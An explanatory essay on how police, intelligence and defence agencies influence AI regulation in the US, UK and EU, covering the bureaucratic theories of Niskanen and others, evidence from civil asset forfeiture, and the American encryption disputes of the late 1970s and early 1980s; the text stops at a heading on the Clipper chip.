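# How police, intelligence and defence agencies shape the rules for advanced AI

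## What security agencies want from AI rules and how they press for it

Security agencies are a state's police forces, intelligence services and defence bodies, together with the interior and defence ministries that represent them. They have to obey AI rules, help to write them and, increasingly, apply them to others. Police forces run face recognition on street cameras, which a law may forbid or restrict. Intelligence services study what foreign states do with AI and advise ministers about it. Under a presidential order of June 2026, the head of an American intelligence agency decides which commercial AI models are powerful enough to call for government attention before release.

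Much of the recent argument concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model loses the label as newer ones overtake it. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its release, for instance to find out whether it could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon.

### The agencies and the ministries behind them

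The central US agency here is the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American systems. It belongs to the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, so in formal texts the Secretary of War acts for it. The Attorney General represents the FBI, and the Secretary of Homeland Security represents the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies, and President Trump chose him in October 2026 to lead the federal task force on AI. The Pentagon's chief technology officer also has a seat on the task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The civilian counterpart to these agencies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a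 small testing body in the Commerce Department.

In the United Kingdom, the Home Office is responsible for the police and the domestic security service, MI5. The Foreign Secretary is responsible for the foreign intelligence service, MI6, and for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The Ministry of Defence represents the armed forces.

The European Union is harder to describe, because policing and intelligence remain mainly national tasks. Each member state's interior ministry speaks for its police when governments meet in Brussels. The EU has no equivalent of the NSA, but it does have agencies of its own: Europol supports national police forces, Frontex guards the external border, and eu-LISA runs the large police and migration databases. A home affairs department inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, represents these agencies' interests.

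Security agencies can press for the AI rules they want from inside government, whereas a company that wants a softer rule has to persuade officials from outside, often in view of its rivals and critics. American lobbyists have to register, but an NSA official who comments on a draft order does not, because commenting on drafts is part of the job. Agencies also hold secret evidence, so few outsiders can check their warnings about threats. Because they use AI themselves, they have a stake in the rules, much as a firm selling a product does. Unlike a firm, they have no shareholders and answer to elected ministers. Scholars of bureaucracy disagree about whether agencies seek larger budgets, wider missions or simply fewer obstacles to their work.

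### Exemption, access and authority

Security agencies ask for three things from AI rules. One is an exemption, which frees them from a rule. A national security exclusion, like the one in Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, takes national security activity entirely out of a law's scope. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) argue in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that a government can escape the Act's safeguards merely by classifying a system as a national security tool. A law enforcement exception is narrower and lets police do, under conditions, what the same law forbids or restricts for others.

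Access means a duty on companies to let agencies into messages, devices or the AI models themselves. US rules on access to AI models are still mild. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Developers may decline, though an agency might prefer access to be mandatory.

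The same order gives the NSA's director authority, meaning the power to apply a rule to others. The director decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark, a test of AI capability whose content and pass mark are secret. The benchmark measures only skill at cyber operations, so the legal category is narrower than the everyday meaning of "frontier model".

Exemptions, access and authority each burden different people. An exemption removes a protection from the people the agency watches. Access burdens companies, and also their customers if it weakens security. Giving an agency more authority partly means taking it from other departments, which resist. In May 2026 officials in Washington fought over whether intelligence agencies should have a larger role in assessing new models. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that CAISI took down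 a web page announcing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI because of White House sensitivities.

### How a rule comes into being

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the Commission, which sends the text to the Council of the EU, made up of member state governments, and to the elected European Parliament. In the Council, civil servants from national ministries work through the draft in working parties until the governments agree on a common position. In Parliament, committees prepare amendments before the full house votes on its position. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both approve it. *Automating Authority*, a study of AI in European policing and border control by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, points out that the treaties give police agencies no formal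 role in this process. The agencies instead exert influence through the Commission's home affairs department during drafting, and through interior ministries once the text reaches the Council.

American rules on AI differ in legal force. A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. It can place new duties on companies and punish breaches. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct the NSA to build a benchmark, but it cannot create a licensing system without authority from Congress. Order 14409 expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, and its instructions depend on Congress providing the money. Agencies can also issue rules that bind companies, using powers that Congress has delegated by statute. The agency publishes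 a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which courts can strike down. Military and foreign affairs functions are exempt from the comment procedure, so a security agency may be able to issue a rule without consulting the public.

### The routes of influence

Drafting the rules is the most direct route, and it attracts little notice because it is a ministry's ordinary work. It also lets the drafter choose the starting point for debate. In Britain, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, is preparing a law on police face recognition. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives as one reason that current law does not give the police "sufficient confidence to use it at significantly greater scale". The Home Office framed the questions, commissioned the evaluation and ran the opinion survey. It asked when and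 how police should use the technology, and assumed that they would. However, the consultation also proposed limits on discretion and an oversight body with enforcement powers, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised an independent watchdog.

Closed meetings give security agencies another way to influence AI rules. In 2020 the officials who link national police forces to Europol set up the European Clearing Board, an informal body to steer Europol's innovation work. The board's Strategic Group on AI met at least 19 times between the AI Act's proposal and its adoption. Statewatch obtained the agendas through document requests and found the Act on all but one of them.

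Agencies also use secret briefings, where they can show ministers or legislators evidence that opponents of a measure will never see and so cannot answer. The prospect of such a briefing may also influence companies. *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), a commentary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes "off the books" regulation in which the big AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. In this account, the companies expect that an alarming discovery would reach the president and Congress and lead to stricter law, so they take care to show products that look safe. This is one commentator's reading of the mood in the industry, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

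Security agencies also work on technical standards, which get less attention than they deserve. A law may require a face recognition system to be accurate but leave it to a standard to define how accuracy is measured and on whose faces. Europol, Frontex and other EU agencies cooperate in an Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which has a working group on the evaluation and standardisation of biometric systems. Europol and Frontex also help to choose the topics of the EU's security research programme, and so influence some of the products that regulators will later have to judge. The NSA's benchmark also functions as a standard, but outsiders cannot read it, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises it for this.

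Governments can also write conditions into their purchasing contracts without a vote in the legislature. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys for the US government, was considering privacy and security standards for suppliers whose language models process government information. Defence ministries can set such conditions too, and they usually have more money to spend.

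Finally, officials make informal requests to companies, some backed by legal powers and others only by the official's standing. The Commerce Department's export control office can send an "is informed" letter, which tells a single exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes these letters as part of a wider turn to existing powers and informal coordination in place of AI legislation. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The NSA has pushed back against such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle because a request made by telephone leaves no text to compare.

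### How to tell whether an agency changed a rule

An agency that presses for something and gets it did not necessarily cause the outcome, and political scientists have struggled to measure influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the available methods. Researchers using process-tracing follow the chain from a group's request through its meetings to the decision. They tend to underestimate influence, because secret lobbying leaves gaps in the chain and they may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Others ask participants or observers who was influential, but the answers mix fact with reputation and exaggeration. A third method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with the outcome. It can detect the effects of secret lobbying but tends to overestimate influence, because other explanations for the match are hard to rule out.

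When security agencies get the rules they asked for, explanations other than lobbying are unusually strong. If an interior ministry asks for an exception for its police and the final law contains one, other governments may have wanted it for their own police, voters may have been frightened by a recent attack, or the drafters may have included it from the start because they expected the demand. Dür's review also covers the opposite error of assuming that a group had no influence because it missed its goal, when it may still have prevented something worse. Some groups also get their way without asking. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a study based on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, notes how little researchers know about success without active lobbying.

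A workable test of an agency's influence compares what the agency asked for, the text before and after it asked, and what others with a say wanted anyway. The case for influence is stronger when the text moves towards the agency's request soon after the agency makes it, on a point nobody else cared about.

A leaked May 2026 draft of Order 14409 provided for a 90-day window before release, but the order that the president signed in June has 30 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that between the two versions, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned him, worried that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Critics of the draft would have wanted a shorter window, and the timing is consistent with their influence, but neither fact shows who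 shortened it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports a smaller change: the Commerce Secretary now acts through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, whom the draft had left out.

The NSA has a leading role in both versions, but without a record of what the agency requested, this does not show whether it got what it wanted. Powerful people outside the NSA had their own reasons to favour such a plan. The national cyber director had already proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and a faction that reportedly included the Treasury Secretary wanted the order signed.

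In one document, the Innovation Hub credits the European Clearing Board's AI group with having "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including on remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. The agendas give this claim some support, since they show that the group was writing a two-page position paper in March 2022 while a Council working party prepared to discuss the articles on law enforcement. Yet Statewatch could not verify the claim, which comes from the police side's own account of its work, and Dür warns that organisations exaggerate their influence to impress their members. The French government was also pushing in the same direction. The documents prove that the board made a sustained effort to influence the Act, but at most suggest that it succeeded.

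### The case for involving the agencies

There are still good reasons for agencies to take part in rule-making. They see attacks and foreign programmes that a civilian regulator learns of late or never, and a rule on dangerous AI capabilities written without that knowledge may guard against the wrong danger. They also employ people who can test for those capabilities, and such people are scarce elsewhere in government. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports, citing Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, that less than 1 per cent of people with AI doctorates go into government. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency able to red-team the top models, that is, to attack them to find their flaws, but this is too strong, since CAISI has testing agreements with several developers.

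Police and interior ministries are also responsible when something goes wrong. The Home Office, which wants live face recognition used more widely, reports that the technology led directly to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were for offences involving violence against women and girls. Legislators who propose to ban the practice should still address these figures, although they count arrests rather than convictions and do not show how many of the suspects officers would have found by other means.

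Frazier and Rozenshtein contend that blocking a formal review process does not keep the government away from frontier models, because officials then get access through back channels, on terms that vary from case to case. A written role for the government at least gives critics something to contest. Uren would use the intelligence agencies' expertise wherever they have it but would not put them in charge of assessing models as a whole, because some of the gravest worries about AI concern biological and chemical weapons, which are outside the NSA's field.

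## Why agencies seek larger budgets and missions: the theories and the evidence

Security agencies can have good reasons to take part in rule-making and still ask for more money or power than the public interest requires. Scholars explain this in several ways, and each explanation suggests different things that a police force or an intelligence service will want from a rule on AI. The best known is the budget-maximising model, in which an agency's head seeks the largest budget that its political sponsor will grant. Other scholars think officials care more about money they can spend freely, interesting work, independence or their agency's reputation. Most of these motives can also lead to mission expansion, the growth of an agency's tasks or powers beyond its original ones.

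### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

William Niskanen, an economist and former US Defense Department analyst, developed the model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials pursue their own interests like everybody else, whereas economists of the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, as Weimer (2013) recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*. Niskanen had argued in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) that an official's salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the bureau's budget. The ability to change things rises with it too, so even an official with little interest in money has a reason to want a larger budget.

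The model has one bureau and one sponsor, usually a legislature or one of its committees. The sponsor pays a lump sum for a promised total of work, such as a year of border patrols, rather than paying for each unit. The bureau proposes both the total and the sum, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse the offer.

Let Q stand for the bureau's output. Its value to the sponsor is B = aQ − bQ², so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The lowest possible cost of producing it is C = cQ + dQ², so each additional unit costs more. The sponsor gains most where the value of one more unit, a − 2bQ, equals its cost, c + 2dQ. Solving for Q gives the efficient output:

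Q = (a − c) / (2(b + d))

The head of the bureau wants the largest budget instead, and the most the sponsor would ever pay for an output is its full value, B. Two limits stop the bureau from growing for ever. One is that the budget has to cover the cost. Setting B equal to C gives the budget-constrained output, which is exactly twice the efficient one:

Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

The other limit is the sponsor's demand. Once output reaches a / (2b), one more unit is worth nothing to the sponsor, so promising more output no longer brings in more money. This level is the demand-constrained output. The bureau stops at whichever limit it reaches first.

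If a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the efficient output is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 to the sponsor and cost 800, leaving a surplus of 800. The bureau instead offers 40 units for 2,400, which equals both their value and their cost, so the surplus is zero. Nobody in this bureau is idle and an auditor would find no waste, yet the last unit costs about 100 and is worth about 20. The demand limit of 50 units does not affect the result because the bureau could not cover the cost of producing that many.

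If the work were cheaper, with a constant cost of 20 per unit (d = 0), the bureau would stop at 50 units and collect 2,500 for work it could do for 1,000. Niskanen calls the remaining 1,500 "fat". He argued that the bureau's only concern about costs in this situation is to make sure they use up the budget.

### The assumptions behind the result

This argument depends mainly on the bureau's private knowledge of its costs. A sponsor who knew that 20 units cost 800 would order 20 units and pay 800. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Friedman describes how the bureau prevents this. It finds the largest output whose cost stays just below its value, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. In the example, the sponsor has to believe that 20 units would cost at least 1,600, twice the true figure.

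The all-or-nothing offer matters almost as much. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, points out that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, charging the sponsor the full value of every unit. Real sponsors can resist. Budget talks normally start from last year's figure, so a sponsor who refuses an offer still gets something. Suppose refusal leaves the sponsor with 10 units at their cost of 300, a surplus of 600. The bureau must then offer the sponsor at least that surplus, so the most it can propose is 30 units for 1,500. A sponsor can also gain by understating how much it values the work, according to *The sponsor strikes back*, a thesis on budget bargaining. If the sponsor in the example convinces the bureau that a is only 80, the bureau again settles for 30 units and 1,500, and the sponsor keeps a surplus of 600. Miller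 and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), went further and attributed the growth of government more to how legislatures oversee bureaus than to the bureaus' desire for money.

Secrecy weakens most of these defences. Few legislators are allowed to see a classified programme, and those who are cannot ask an independent engineer what it ought to cost. Rival suppliers cannot offer to do the same work for less if they do not know it exists. Niskanen's example of a "pure" bureau was the Defense Department, which sells nothing by the unit and has no competitor whose costs a legislature could use for comparison.

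An intelligence service also has an advantage that the basic model leaves out. It reports on the dangers its work is meant to counter, so it influences the sponsor's view of the value, B, as well as of the cost. If reports of a new threat raise a from 100 to 110, the bureau's output rises from 40 to 45 and its budget from 2,400 to 2,925, an increase of more than a fifth. The threat may be real, but the sponsor has nobody else to ask. Niskanen expected bureaus to spend much of their time on this kind of promotion, citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" to be met regardless of cost.

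### Money to spend freely

The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in 1974 that a bureau that spends its whole budget on output leaves nothing for its managers to enjoy. They proposed that officials maximise the discretionary budget, which is the difference between what the sponsor pays and the minimum cost of the work. Civil service rules forbid officials to pocket this money, so they benefit from it in other ways. Weimer mentions perks and easier management, since a manager with money to spare doesn't need to push staff very hard.

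In the example, the gap between value and minimum cost is widest at 20 units, so the prediction is now that a bureau of this kind produces the efficient amount but charges 1,600 for it.

| Case | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Sponsor's surplus | Bureau's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor knows the costs | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Bureau maximises its total budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
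| The same bureau, but the sponsor has a fallback or bluffs | 30 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 600 | 0 |
| Bureau maximises its discretionary budget | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Niskanen later accepted this view. He revised the model in 1975, and in *A Reassessment* (1996) he said that economists should drop budget maximisation entirely and assume that officials maximise the discretionary budget. He had seen too much waste in government to believe that waste was a special case, and later research had found only a weak link between officials' salaries and the size of their bureaus' budgets. He also suspected that his years as a defence analyst had misled him. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service, so they may have a stronger interest in its growth than civil servants who can move elsewhere. His reassessment therefore weakens the original model for civilian government but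 leaves it some force in defence.

In the revised theory, politicians on the committee can also obtain part of the slack by threatening closer scrutiny. They use it for their own purposes, such as contracts and jobs in their districts, so neither they nor the agency has much reason to look for savings.

### Interesting work, independence and a good name

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want growth at all. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) he separated an agency's core budget, which pays for its own staff and running costs, from money that passes through to contractors, claimants or other public bodies. Senior officials gain much less from the money that passes through. They also have to work hard to argue for an increase whose benefits go largely to junior staff. He expected them to put their effort into "bureau-shaping" instead,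 which means turning their office into a small, central unit that advises ministers and moving routine work elsewhere. His theory fitted Britain in the late 1980s, when ministries transferred much of their work to separate executive agencies without the resistance that Niskanen's theory would suggest. Police forces differ because most of their money pays for their own officers.

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value autonomy above money. By autonomy he meant a clear task that no rival disputes and enough freedom from outsiders to carry it out. His favourite evidence was the work agencies turned down. J. Edgar Hoover, director of the FBI for almost half a century, kept the bureau out of drug enforcement for years, although it would have brought more agents and money. He feared that drug money would corrupt his agents and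 damage the bureau. Leaders who put autonomy first will also distrust joint ventures and tasks that create enemies.

By contrast, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, part of the Treasury, pressed Congress to pass the Marijuana Tax Act of 1937. Benson (2009), in *Escalating the War on Drugs*, attributes the campaign to the bureau's need for a new reason to exist while the FBI was competing with it for the attention of Congress and the public. He infers this motive from the circumstances, but the two cases still suggest that how secure an agency is affects whether it refuses new work or seeks it.

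Daniel Carpenter, another American political scientist, argued in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010) that agencies earn autonomy by building a reputation among several audiences, including legislators, courts, companies and the press. The second book is about the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines in the United States. The agency has a reason to be cautious, because patients harmed by a bad drug are visible and can ruin its reputation, while most patients harmed by a delay never learn of it. An agency that clears AI models for release would be in a similar position. An intelligence service, by contrast, cannot advertise its successes and depends on its reputation among a small audience with access to secrets.

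These theories differ most clearly over the three things agencies want from AI rules. In Niskanen's original account, agencies want authority because it justifies a larger budget. In Wilson's, they value authority for its own sake, provided no other department shares it, and they want exemptions because every rule gives some outsider a say in how the agency works. A bureau-shaping official would want to set the pass mark and brief the president, but would leave routine testing to someone else.

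### What studies of budgets have found

Researchers began to test Niskanen's model seriously about ten years after the book. In *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, McGuire (1981) derived the prediction that total spending on a public service should fall when each unit becomes more expensive. In the example, if c rises from 20 to 40, the bureau can cover the cost of only 30 units, and its budget drops from 2,400 to 2,100. McGuire compared this and a second prediction, about the demand for public employees, with existing research on government and found support for neither. Niskanen later read the evidence on costs more favourably, but admitted that it was contradictory and could not settle the matter, because nobody knows how much voters want the services.

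*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion 1991) collects appraisals by political scientists and economists, who examined officials' careers, political attitudes and votes as well as budgets. Weimer, who cites the volume for the first two decades of tests, calls the record mixed. In his chapter, Kiewiet (1991) reports a study by the economist Thomas Borcherding, who related government growth to changes in income, wealth and population. Rising public demand accounted for only about half of the growth. Ambitious officials may be responsible for some of the rest, but so may politicians and organised interests, and the size of the unexplained share is not enough to tell which. Niskanen conceded that none of the tests he knew of could separate bureaucratic from political causes.

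He thought the best support came from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's research on school districts in Oregon and New York. If a district's fallback budget was too small to keep the schools open, voters faced something close to an all-or-nothing offer. Spending per pupil in these districts was about 15 per cent higher than in districts with an adequate fallback. This is good evidence for the bargaining part of the theory, which holds that whoever makes the offer gains when refusal is painful. It is weaker evidence about motives, since a devoted school superintendent would use the same advantage.

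Surveys of officials give the model less support. Government Executive (2002) describes research by the political scientist Julie Dolan, who compared the views of senior US federal executives with those of the public in 1996 and 1997. The executives wanted more spending than the public on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. While 47 per cent of the public favoured higher spending on Social Security, the state pension scheme, fewer than 10 per cent of the executives did. The executives also did not put their own agencies' programmes ahead of other priorities. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all officials want larger budgets, although officials may describe themselves as thriftier than they are at budget time.

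### Police and the property they seize

Research on American police provides a sharper test because a change in the law altered how much police could keep. Civil forfeiture allows the authorities to take property they connect with a crime, even if the owner is never convicted. The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 let local police receive up to 80 per cent of the proceeds of drug cases (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017, *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives*). In 1986 the Justice Department began to "adopt" seizures local police had made on their own and to return most of the money to them. Police in North Carolina could therefore avoid a state law that gives such money to schools.

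Law enforcement bodies had asked for the change. Benson lists the witnesses who spoke for sharing at congressional hearings in 1983: the Customs Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal prosecutor's office, police departments and sheriffs. Nobody represented the mayors, councils and county commissions that approve police budgets. When Congress voted in 1988 to stop police from using the federal programme to evade state law, police organisations demanded repeal. A North Carolina official warned that ending the payments would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg" and that police would probably not seize the assets without a share.

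Drug arrests rose from about 708,000 in 1984 to 1.36 million in 1989, and from 6.1 to 9.6 per cent of all arrests. In *Police Bureaucracies, Their Incentives, and the War on Drugs*, Benson, Rasmussen and Sollars (1995) considered whether police were serving the public or their own budgets, and linked the shift to the 1984 law. Benson adds that crack cocaine, the usual explanation, reached American cities only in late 1985, after the increase had begun. The timing is consistent with the law having caused the increase but does not prove it, because President Reagan had already declared a campaign against drugs in 1982. Drug arrests also fell by a quarter between 1989 and 1991 while federal forfeiture income stayed near or above its 1989 level, so other factors clearly mattered too.

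The 1995 study found that Florida police agencies that seized more also spent more, but this correlation does not show which caused which. Baicker and Jacobson make this criticism in *Finders Keepers* (2004) and use better data. They combined county budgets with records of seizures under the federal programme from 1990 to 1998, and under state programmes in Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. By following the same counties over time, they could examine how a county's police funding changed in the year after large seizures.

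For every additional dollar that police seized through the federal programme, counties cut their own police funding by an estimated $1.55 across the whole sample and $1.31 in the five states. Baicker and Jacobson treat this as a full offset. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the federal records cover large judicial districts and they had to divide the seizures among counties by population. For seizures under state programmes, the cut was only 25 to 40 cents per dollar and could have been zero. Counties in financial trouble offset more of what police seized.

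In a 2007 study in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Baicker and Jacobson found that police seized more and put more effort into drug cases in states where counties let them keep more of the proceeds. They also examined whether police were seizing property to make up for budget cuts, which would reverse cause and effect. To test this, they looked at mayoral election years, when cities spend more on police for reasons unrelated to crime, and found that the extra money changed seizures relatively little.

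Other studies have similar findings. Mast, Benson and Rasmussen (2000) found that drug arrests made up a larger share of all arrests in cities where state law let police keep more of what they seized. Makowsky and colleagues (2019) report in *To Serve and Collect* that some kinds of arrests and seizures rise with local deficits where officials can easily keep the money, but that drug arrests of white people do not. The Institute for Justice's *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue* estimates that seizures under the federal sharing programme rise by 9 per cent for each percentage-point rise in local unemployment. The institute campaigns against forfeiture, but its result is consistent with the academic work.

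The forfeiture studies support the revised theory better than the original one. Police pursued money that they could control, as Migué and Bélanger would expect, but the counties that sponsored them were not passive and took much of it back. The counties could do this because they knew how much police had seized. A legislature that funds a classified programme often lacks that knowledge, so the same check would probably be weaker for an intelligence agency. However, no comparable study of intelligence services exists, and evidence about county police may not apply to people with different careers and work.

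### Five predictions

Much of the behaviour that these theories attribute to self-interest can also come from sincere belief in a mission. An official convinced that a threat is grave will also ask for more money and wider powers. The predictions below are still specific enough to test against the history of encryption, wiretapping, European AI law and model testing.

1. Agencies ask for authority or access even when no money comes with it. Wilson and Carpenter would expect this, whereas on Niskanen's original theory an unfunded power is worth little unless a budget follows later. The FBI's campaign for the wiretap law of 1994 is one place to look. An agency that drops its demand for a power once the funding disappears from the bill would count against the prediction.

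2. Agency heads refuse or give away tasks that would make enemies or let outsiders supervise their main work, even if the tasks are well funded. It would count against this if an agency readily accepted such a task, without first asking for protection from the consequences.

3. Agencies fight rivals for tasks close to their own core work, and they fight about as hard when little money is at stake. The contest between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over testing AI models should show this. An agency that willingly hands over a core task, or accepts joint control where it could have had sole control, would be evidence against it.

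4. Agencies prefer an exemption from a rule to money for complying with it. A pure budget-maximiser would take the money, because compliance requires staff. Agencies that trade an exemption for funding would contradict the prediction, and so would agencies that ask for more rules. The British Home Office is already an awkward case, since it wants a law on face recognition partly to give police the confidence to use it more.

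5. Agencies resist outside measurement of their costs and results, most of all where their work is secret. This is the prediction that best separates self-interest from sincere concern, because an official who only wants to meet a threat has less reason to hide what the work costs. Real secrets complicate the test, so the fair comparison is over figures that would endanger no operation, such as total staff costs or the error rate of a face recognition system. An agency that gives such figures to independent auditors before anyone compels it to would count against the prediction.

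## The American encryption disputes, 1975 to 2000

The American disputes over encryption are a good first test of these predictions because they concerned the NSA's core work and involved hardly any money in the early years. Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure, called a cipher, that depends on a secret number called the key. Someone without the key can still try every possible key, but each binary digit, or bit, added to its length doubles the number to try. Until the mid-1970s, governments were almost the only users of good ciphers, and most American expertise in them was inside the NSA.

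In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on a declassified NSA history, reports that the agency regarded the Stanford technique as classified, although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret material. By then it was too late to keep the ideas secret, and about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of the RSA report.

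### The NSA and the universities

The NSA tried to gain influence over research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds much American basic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA "control" over all cryptographic work. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), found no law, policy or regulation to support this. Fred Weingarten, the foundation official who received the visitors, agreed to send them grant proposals for comment but refused secret reviews. He wrote in a file note that the NSA was worried about its secrets, but also seemed to want to "corner a bureaucratic expertise" in a growing field.

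The foundation's director then offered to let the NSA fund some of this research through a programme of perhaps $2–3 million. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, called the idea "most attractive". In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his work because the NSA wanted to. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency might classify his results. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the foundation gave him a grant that December, on condition that he show it any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days. A few million dollars was a tiny sum for the largest American intelligence agency, so Niskanen's original theory explains little here. Wilson's theory fits better, since he expected agencies to protect their area of responsibility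 regardless of how much money was at stake.

Researchers also faced legal threats. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers on cryptography might break the arms export laws. Hellman and two students were due to present such papers at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer thought they could go ahead, but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if he were convicted. Hellman read the students' papers while they stood beside him on stage, and nobody was prosecuted. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

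A 1951 law requires the Patent Office to forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if the head of a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. On 21 April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device he had developed with National Science Foundation money. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed it with anyone outside the federal government. The order stated no reason or end date and allowed no appeal. The Patent Office withdrew it in June, after his university protested and newspapers reported on it. Inman called the order an error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print.

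Inman himself approved another secrecy order that spring, on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and three colleagues. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the NSA's own history of the decision. The agency's research directorate and the directorate that protects American communications both opposed secrecy, and an official pointed out that the device used well-known techniques. The operations directorate considered the device dangerous, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted this order as well, in October.

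In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel undermined the NSA's legal position by advising the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The administration kept the opinion private for almost two years, until a House subcommittee published it. Inman told the subcommittee that he disagreed with it and that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

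In January 1979 Inman made the NSA's case in public. He argued that foreign governments might learn from American research that their own codes were weak and replace them, and that academics might publish principles on which American codes relied. The second danger worried the agency so much, Wallerstein explains, because code equipment stays in use for decades. In 1982 some American machines dated from soon after the Second World War. Inman wanted powers like those that let the government classify private work on atomic energy, but suggested limiting them to a small core of information, with the burden of proof on the government and review by a court. Despite these substantial concessions, his bill was "dead on arrival", in the words of the NSA history. Congress wanted to remove Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that touched academic freedom.

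That left persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency would answer promptly and explain its objections as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply with the NSA's requests. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one, and doubted that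 anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful for building real systems.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Participation was substantial for a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and it gave the agency an early look at much of the research. But the scheme could not stop a determined author, and the NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the scheme a failure and called for a law providing limited review before publication, but none was passed. Inman recalled that the voluntary system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

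### The Clipper chip

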